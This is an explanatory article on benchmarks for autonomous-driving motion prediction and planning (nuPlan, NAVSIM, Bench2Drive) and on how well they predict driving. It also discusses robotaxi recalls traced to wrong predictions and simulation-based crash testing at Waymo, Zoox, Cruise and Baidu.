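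Averages also hide how much predictors differ on difficult cases. On Argoverse 2's validation data, QCNet's minFDE was 3 cm worse than MoCAR's for agents that turned by less than 45 degrees, but 38 cm worse for the 3,007 that turned more sharply.

### Three ways to test a planner

*NuPlan* (2021), which proposed the nuPlan benchmark, argued that forecasting benchmarks cannot test planning because they give the car no destination and ignore how agents respond to one another's actions. Developers now commonly test planners on nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

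| | nuPlan | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Recorded | Recorded, without the easy ones | Scenarios built in CARLA |
| Usual input | Exact positions and a map | Real camera and lidar data | Simulated camera and lidar data |
| Length of a test | 15 s | 4 s | A route of about 150 m |
| Planning | A new plan ten times a second | One plan | New plans throughout the route |
| Other cars | Replayed or reactive | Replayed | Reactive |

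NAVSIM leaves out scenes that need little skill. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a car that keeps its speed and heading constant scores 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered recordings. The developers removed scenes where this baseline scored above 80 and scenes where the human driver scored below 80, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining test scenes, the baseline scores 20.6 and the human drivers score 94.8.

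The planner sees the start of a scene and commits to a four-second plan. A simulated controller then follows the plan while the other agents repeat their recorded motion. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
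- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise.
- **TTC** (time to collision) drops from 1 to 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading.
- **C** (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner estimates a car could safely cover.

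A smooth, safe plan that covers 70% of the possible distance gets a score of (5 + 2 + 3.5) / 12, or 0.875. The score falls by at least half if the car also hits a traffic cone, and it is zero if the car leaves the road.

The benchmark calculates PDMS for each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to the averaged components instead. For UniAD, an end-to-end system, that would give 79.3 from the published averages, but its actual score is 83.4. The difference arises probably because failures cluster in the same scenes. For example, a car that leaves the road may also make little progress, but the scene's score is already zero and can't fall further.

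Planners have little room left to raise their scores on the original version of NAVSIM. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for its best planner, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8.

Bench2Drive has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of scenario. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, then averages the results across routes. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) cautions that the routes are too short to test long-term planning, and that planners have already trained in the same simulated towns.

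### Doubling the forecast score without changing the driving

The best-known evidence against distance scores comes from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They tested planners on nuPlan in open and closed loop. The open-loop score depends on how closely a planner's eight-second plan matches the human driver's path and heading. The closed-loop scores measure the driving itself, including collisions, progress and comfort. All scores run from 0 to 100.

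| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it receives no information about other road users. It extends the ego vehicle's own motion along the centre of the lane, which is usually close to what the human driver did. In closed loop, its small errors build up and can take it off the road. By contrast, the Intelligent Driver Model can drive safely and still lose open-loop score if it chooses a different lane from the human driver.

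PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score may have little to do with how well it drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so PDM-Hybrid keeps that part of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a neural network to adjust the rest. This doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drives. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the open- and closed-loop scores.

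The closed-loop test has its own biases. PDM-Closed chooses among candidate plans using a formula very similar to nuPlan's scoring rules, which gives it an advantage. *Towards learning-based planning* also warns that the Intelligent Driver Model may benefit when the surrounding traffic also follows it. That advantage appears small, since the model scored 77 in such traffic and 76 among replayed cars.

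### Comparing NAVSIM with Bench2Drive

NAVSIM's developers designed PDMS to avoid the weaknesses of distance scores. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, researchers at Bosch tested whether PDMS predicts results on Bench2Drive, using published scores for eight planners that had results on both benchmarks.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving score | PDMS rank | Driving rank | Squared difference |
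|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n planners and a rank difference d for each:

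ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.905. The paper reports 0.90 and a 0.2% probability that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong.

With only eight planners, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the top five, ρ is 0.6, which is not statistically significant. PDMS therefore appears useful for separating strong planners from weak ones, but there is little evidence that it can identify the best of the top planners.

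SafeDrive falls furthest, from third to fifth. It has the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance, but its progress score is only 84.3, compared with 88.6 for SparseDriveV2 and 91.3 for DriveSuprim. The Bosch team attributes the fall to overly cautious driving, which lowers SafeDrive's score only slightly on NAVSIM but leads to penalties for slow driving and timeouts on Bench2Drive.

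Two details in the paper weaken this explanation. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the planners that overtook SafeDrive, have even lower progress scores (82.3 and 81.8). The team also says it used the version of Bench2Drive's rules that reports slow driving separately instead of lowering the driving score for it. Random variation could account for part of the fall, because a planner's driving score can differ by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

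Progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) of any part of PDMS, and collision avoidance had the lowest (0.45). The eight planners differed little in collision avoidance, all scoring between 97.8 and 99.5, so the low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

### A correlation that depends on one system

The Bosch team also compared plain distance error with driving score for seven systems. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, meaning that lower error tends to go with better driving, but the table in their paper gives a different result.

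| System | Distance error | Driving score | Error rank, lowest first | Driving rank, lowest first | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 7 | 1 | 36 |

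The squared differences add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/336, or about −0.14. With seven systems, a correlation must be above about 0.79 or below about −0.79 to be statistically significant, and neither value is. Without TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest driving score, the correlation becomes +0.37, so lower error would go with worse driving. The table has too few systems to show whether distance error is related to driving.

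It also can't be compared directly with the 0.90 for PDMS, because only three systems appear in both tables and the driving scores here follow stricter rules that deduct points for slow driving. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under these rules and 73.86 under the less strict ones.

Published scores vary for other reasons too. ThinkTwice scores 39.9 in the table above, 52.8 in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) and 62.4 in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. Small changes in how engineers prepare the input can affect scores as much as the choice of planner. *Bench2Drive-Plan* reports that one planner developed for nuPlan scored 37.8 on Bench2Drive when it received whole lanes, and 58.8 when it received only the part of each lane near the car. The planner represents every lane by the same number of points, and Bench2Drive has many more long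 lanes than nuPlan, so with whole lanes the points near the car were too far apart. A predictor that reads a map could have the same problem when moved to a new simulator.

Even a perfect correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive would only link one simulated test to another. It also would not be direct evidence about predictors, because PDMS measures the safety and progress of a planner's own plan. A predictor's forecasts of other cars cannot be scored this way until a planner uses them.

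### Testing recovery without a full simulation

NAVSIM does not test whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a second version of the benchmark that adds this test without running a full closed loop. Before testing any planner, they use Gaussian splatting to render camera views from positions that a car might reach after four seconds. The positions are 5 m apart along the road and 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m from the human driver's path.

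The planner first makes a four-second plan from the real images, then a new plan from each rendered position. Positions close to where the first plan ended count most. Their weights are:

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the end of the first plan, and σ² is 0.1. If distances are in metres, two positions 0.2 m and 0.5 m away would receive 74% and 26% of the weight. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the second plans' scores.

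Cao and colleagues compared this score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.83 when the score used a single plan, and distance error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The new test needs an average of 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second nuPlan simulation.

The improvement from 0.83 to 0.89 is modest, and the 83 planners are variants of only five basic types. Both tests use nuPlan recordings, similar scoring rules and the same car-following traffic, which makes agreement more likely. The planners received exact positions, so the comparison did not test the rendered images. In a separate check, an image-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered ones from the same positions, but 44.2 from the shifted positions. Most of the drop therefore came from having to recover from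 the shift rather than from the rendering. The researchers do not claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

### What happens when one model gets larger

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found much closer agreement between forecast error and driving performance. They trained models of a single design to forecast the motion of several agents at once, using 447,000 hours of driving data. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and their forecast error fell steadily as training compute increased.

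The team then briefly retrained the models to drive the ego vehicle along a given route, and tested them in 30-second simulations with a mixture of replayed and learned traffic. The number of failures also fell, approximately as:

failures = a Cᵇ + K

C is the compute used in the original training, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much compute was added. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop results can be a good guide to driving performance.

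Part of this agreement comes from the definition of failure. A run fails if the car causes a collision or travels a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver did. The driving test therefore rewards resemblance to a human driver, as the training does, and a safe car that drove at a different pace could fail.

The finding may be consistent with the nuPlan results. Models of one design that differ mainly in scale may improve at everything together, whereas planners of different designs can gain accuracy in ways that don't help them drive. The Bosch paper cites the Waymo study as showing that the relationship does not hold across designs, but Baniodeh and colleagues did not test other designs. They only list design, size and training objective as possible reasons other studies found weaker agreement.

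The result may not extend to a predictor that feeds a separate planner. In the driving experiment by Bouzidi and colleagues, using much smaller predictors did not measurably worsen driving performance.

### What a benchmark of rebuilt scenes should report

*DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that reproduces 15 real junctions in CARLA and replays the agents from 800 recorded traffic scenarios. It tests end-to-end systems, so a version for predictors would need several further measurements.

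The first is the fidelity check described earlier, which compares each predictor's forecasts on the original tracks and on the unaltered reconstruction. If 15 cm separates first place from 100th on Argoverse 2, a reconstruction that shifts some predictors' forecasts by 10 cm and leaves others unchanged could easily reorder the leaders.

For altered scenes, the benchmark should include the size of each change, the highest acceleration and curvature in the new track, and whether the recorded future is still possible. If that future is no longer possible, displacement error is not a valid score.

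To measure error while driving, the organizers should run every predictor with the same set of at least two planners, in both replayed and reactive traffic, then repeat the runs and report how much the results vary. They also need enough predictors to compare rankings. A rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant with eight predictors, but only about 0.45 with twenty.

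The simulator should not pause while the predictor computes. DONUT, which had the lowest minFDE in the Argoverse 2 comparison, takes 127 ms per scene on a high-end desktop graphics card. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.9 m in that time, which is more than DONUT's final error of 1.16 m.

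## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

In recall reports filed between 2023 and 2025, Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and General Motors' Cruise told the US road-safety regulator NHTSA that wrong predictions by their robotaxis had led to collisions. Nobody was injured. Testing in a reconstructed scene could probably have exposed the Zoox fault beforehand. The Cruise and Waymo faults would have been harder to find because they involved vehicles that common reconstruction methods simplify or leave out.

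### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was approaching an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then slowed. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

Cruise explains the wrong forecast in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car's sensors detected both sections of the bus at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The software kept forecasting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car acted on that forecast, although its sensors had a clear view of the rear section slowing.

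From 10 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs another 1.7 m to stop. If the bus had already stopped, a forecast that put it a few metres too far forward could have caused the crash. Errors of that size are common even among the leading predictors on Argoverse 2.

A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault. Cruise updated every car within two days of the crash and later filed a recall of 300 vehicles, but it did not explain how the new software handles a hidden section.

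Cruise says extensive simulation showed that similar collisions were extremely unlikely, even under very similar conditions. The crash depended on the positions of the vehicles, the car's speed, and the bus braking within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. A test using one recorded bus would therefore probably have missed the fault. To find it, engineers would have had to vary when the bus braked, as the Scenic platform does when it searches a range of values for failures.

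They would also have needed a simulated two-section bus and software that lost track of the front section. If the simulator had supplied exact positions, the predictor would have received data showing the front section slowing down, and the error would probably have disappeared.

### Zoox and the car in the driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault could occur when a Zoox vehicle was travelling above 40 mph and another car edged out of a driveway towards its lane, then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane, and plan its path accordingly.

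*Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes the company's public statement that its robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected a car to keep going. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Steering right would have made sense if the car had kept going, but it probably took the robotaxi towards where the car stopped.

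In the recall report, the car encroaches "incrementally", while in the public statement it was "quickly approaching". This difference matters when rebuilding the scene, because a confident forecast that the car will enter the lane is easier to defend if the car is moving faster. A car can stop within about 10 cm at 1 m/s, but it needs about 2 m at 5 m/s.

Zoox gives an unusually clear account of how it used simulation. It paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it used simulation and other analysis to confirm that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. On 11 April it identified the cause and began testing an update in simulation and on test vehicles with human drivers. All 270 affected vehicles had the new software by 17 April.

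The speed limit is plausible because a faster car has less time to correct a wrong forecast. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 27 m to stop from 40 mph but only 10 m from 25 mph. Zoox does not say whether the forecast was also better at lower speeds.

This scene would have been fairly easy to build in advance. It needs a driveway, a car in plain view, and several versions in which the car stops at different points. The test should be closed-loop, with the ego vehicle travelling fast enough for the mistake to matter. An open-loop test scored by minFDE could miss the fault, because one forecast of the car stopping would earn a good score, even if the predictor gave it a low probability.

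### Waymo and the towed pickup

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the problem to software that could incorrectly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles over the following weeks.

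The second collision is useful evidence because two cars rarely encounter nearly the same scene on real roads. Both cars failed, so the first failure was probably not a fluke.

Many scene generators would never have produced this case, a pickup towed backwards at an angle, because they allow only motion that a vehicle could perform under its own power. These limits on dynamic feasibility keep impossible driving out of a test, but they can also exclude real vehicles that are being towed.

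### Wrong forecast or wrong decision

Other crashes are harder to attribute to wrong predictions. In June 2022, a Cruise car turning left in San Francisco collided with an oncoming vehicle, injuring two people. Shepardson (2022) reports that federal regulators said the software could "incorrectly predict" an oncoming vehicle's path. But in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*, Cruise describes the defect as hard braking by a safety feature called the reflexive planner.

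Cruise also defends the forecast in a related filing with NHTSA, saying it was reasonable to expect a right turn because the oncoming car was speeding in a right-turn lane. The forecast was wrong, but a good predictor might have made the same one, and a different planner might have avoided the crash. The case is therefore weak evidence of a prediction fault.

Perception and prediction errors can be hard to separate. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Better classification might have improved the forecast without any change to the predictor.

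Uber later ran the crash's sensor data through revised software. The company told investigators that this version would have detected the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before impact, according to The Independent's *Self-driving Uber in fatal crash did not know people could jaywalk*. This tested the whole system on one recording, and the detection distance doesn't show how accurate the new forecasts were.

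Three recalls are also too few to estimate how often wrong forecasts cause crashes. The companies wrote the accounts themselves and had reason to stress how rare each event was. Wrong forecasts that led only to needless braking, or that another driver compensated for, do not appear in these accounts.

More recent recalls concern other behaviour. Waymo recalled vehicles for passing stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and for failing to stop for flooded lanes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Zoox recalled vehicles for crossing lane lines unnecessarily (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025). This change is not good evidence that prediction has improved, because a company can describe what the car did without identifying which component failed.

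### Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal crashes

Companies can also start from crashes between human drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) examined fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They identified 107 crashes, obtained usable records for 91, and had 72 left to simulate after excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads.

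An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, where available, vehicle data recorders. Its staff did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for. Waymo then loaded the estimated motion into a simulator with a 3D map of the site and simulated sensors that imitated limits such as range and delay.

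Replacing a human driver with Waymo's software took more than starting it from the same position. Suppose the human was driving at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a car crossing the road. A car that kept to the limit would take about 1.5 seconds longer to cover the last 100 m. The crossing car might have gone by then, in which case the software would avoid the crash by luck.

The team therefore calculated where the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and adjusted the Waymo car's timing so that both would reach that point at the same moment. They started the car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, then let the software drive normally. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

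In 52 simulations, the software replaced the "initiator", the driver whose unexpected action began the crash, and avoided all 52 crashes. Much of this follows from its design, because a car that obeys red lights and stays in its lane does not start crashes by breaking those rules. Replacing the "responder", the driver who had to react, was a harder test. In those 39 simulations, the software avoided 32 crashes (82%), made four less severe, and left three unchanged. In all three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

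The result depends heavily on how the other road user behaves. In the simulations, the other road user never tries to avoid the crash, even if they did in reality. Scanlon and colleagues call this assumption generally conservative, since drivers often brake or steer before an impact. But it can also make the software look better. The Zoox robotaxi's manoeuvre failed because the other driver stopped, and it might have worked if they had kept going, so a simulation in which the driver never reacts would have missed the failure.

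The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, including any vehicles that might have blocked the view. Each crash had only one reconstructed version, except for variations in traffic-light timing where it was uncertain. Scanlon and colleagues note that some crashes at junctions were avoided by small margins, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome. Repeating a run five times tests for randomness in the software and simulator, not errors in the police evidence.

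*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never impaired. In the 16 responder cases where the software had needed to brake or steer urgently, it avoided 12 crashes and the model avoided 10. The driving before each emergency was the same for both, so the comparison covers only their reactions. A difference of two crashes is small, although the software also had a lower estimated risk of serious injury in every case.

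Waymo uses the same kind of comparison in routine testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. One software release braked earlier than its predecessor and had more simulated collisions, yet it still met Waymo's criteria. All these tests measure the whole driving system, so a good result could come from accurate forecasts or from a planner that compensates for inaccurate ones.

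Newer methods model how the other driver reacts. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a method for generating crashes in which drivers form an intention, notice the danger and respond before impact. CrashSim's drivers brake harder as the collision approaches, as drivers do in real crashes, whereas cars generated by STRIVE mostly accelerate into the conflict.

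### Apollo World and generated test drives

Companies now also generate traffic that never happened. On 3 November 2026, the Chinese company Baidu introduced Apollo World, a world model, meaning a learned model that generates how a scene develops and responds to the car. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that simulated cars and pedestrians react to the vehicle under test, and that simulated camera and lidar data feed back into the vehicle's software. Apollo World can simulate complete trips as well as single manoeuvres. Baidu says it already uses the system to train and test its Apollo Go robotaxis.

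In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Baidu's chief research architect, Wang Liang, argues that a log replay test becomes invalid if, for example, new software changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did. This objection is fair for merges but too strong for ordinary scenes.

Developers also use simulation to reduce the cost of road testing. The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports that, according to Baidu, each new version of its driving model requires an average of more than 700,000 km of road testing. The company claims that Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day. At that rate, it could match the road-test distance in about a week.

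However, the distance driven in a simulator doesn't measure its fidelity. Cruise's cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had only one collision like the one with the bus. A simulator could cover the same distance in about 16 days and never reproduce that collision if its buses were rigid or its tracker never lost sight of their front sections. A more informative figure would be the share of failures from Baidu's road tests that also occur when the same software drives the same routes in Apollo World.
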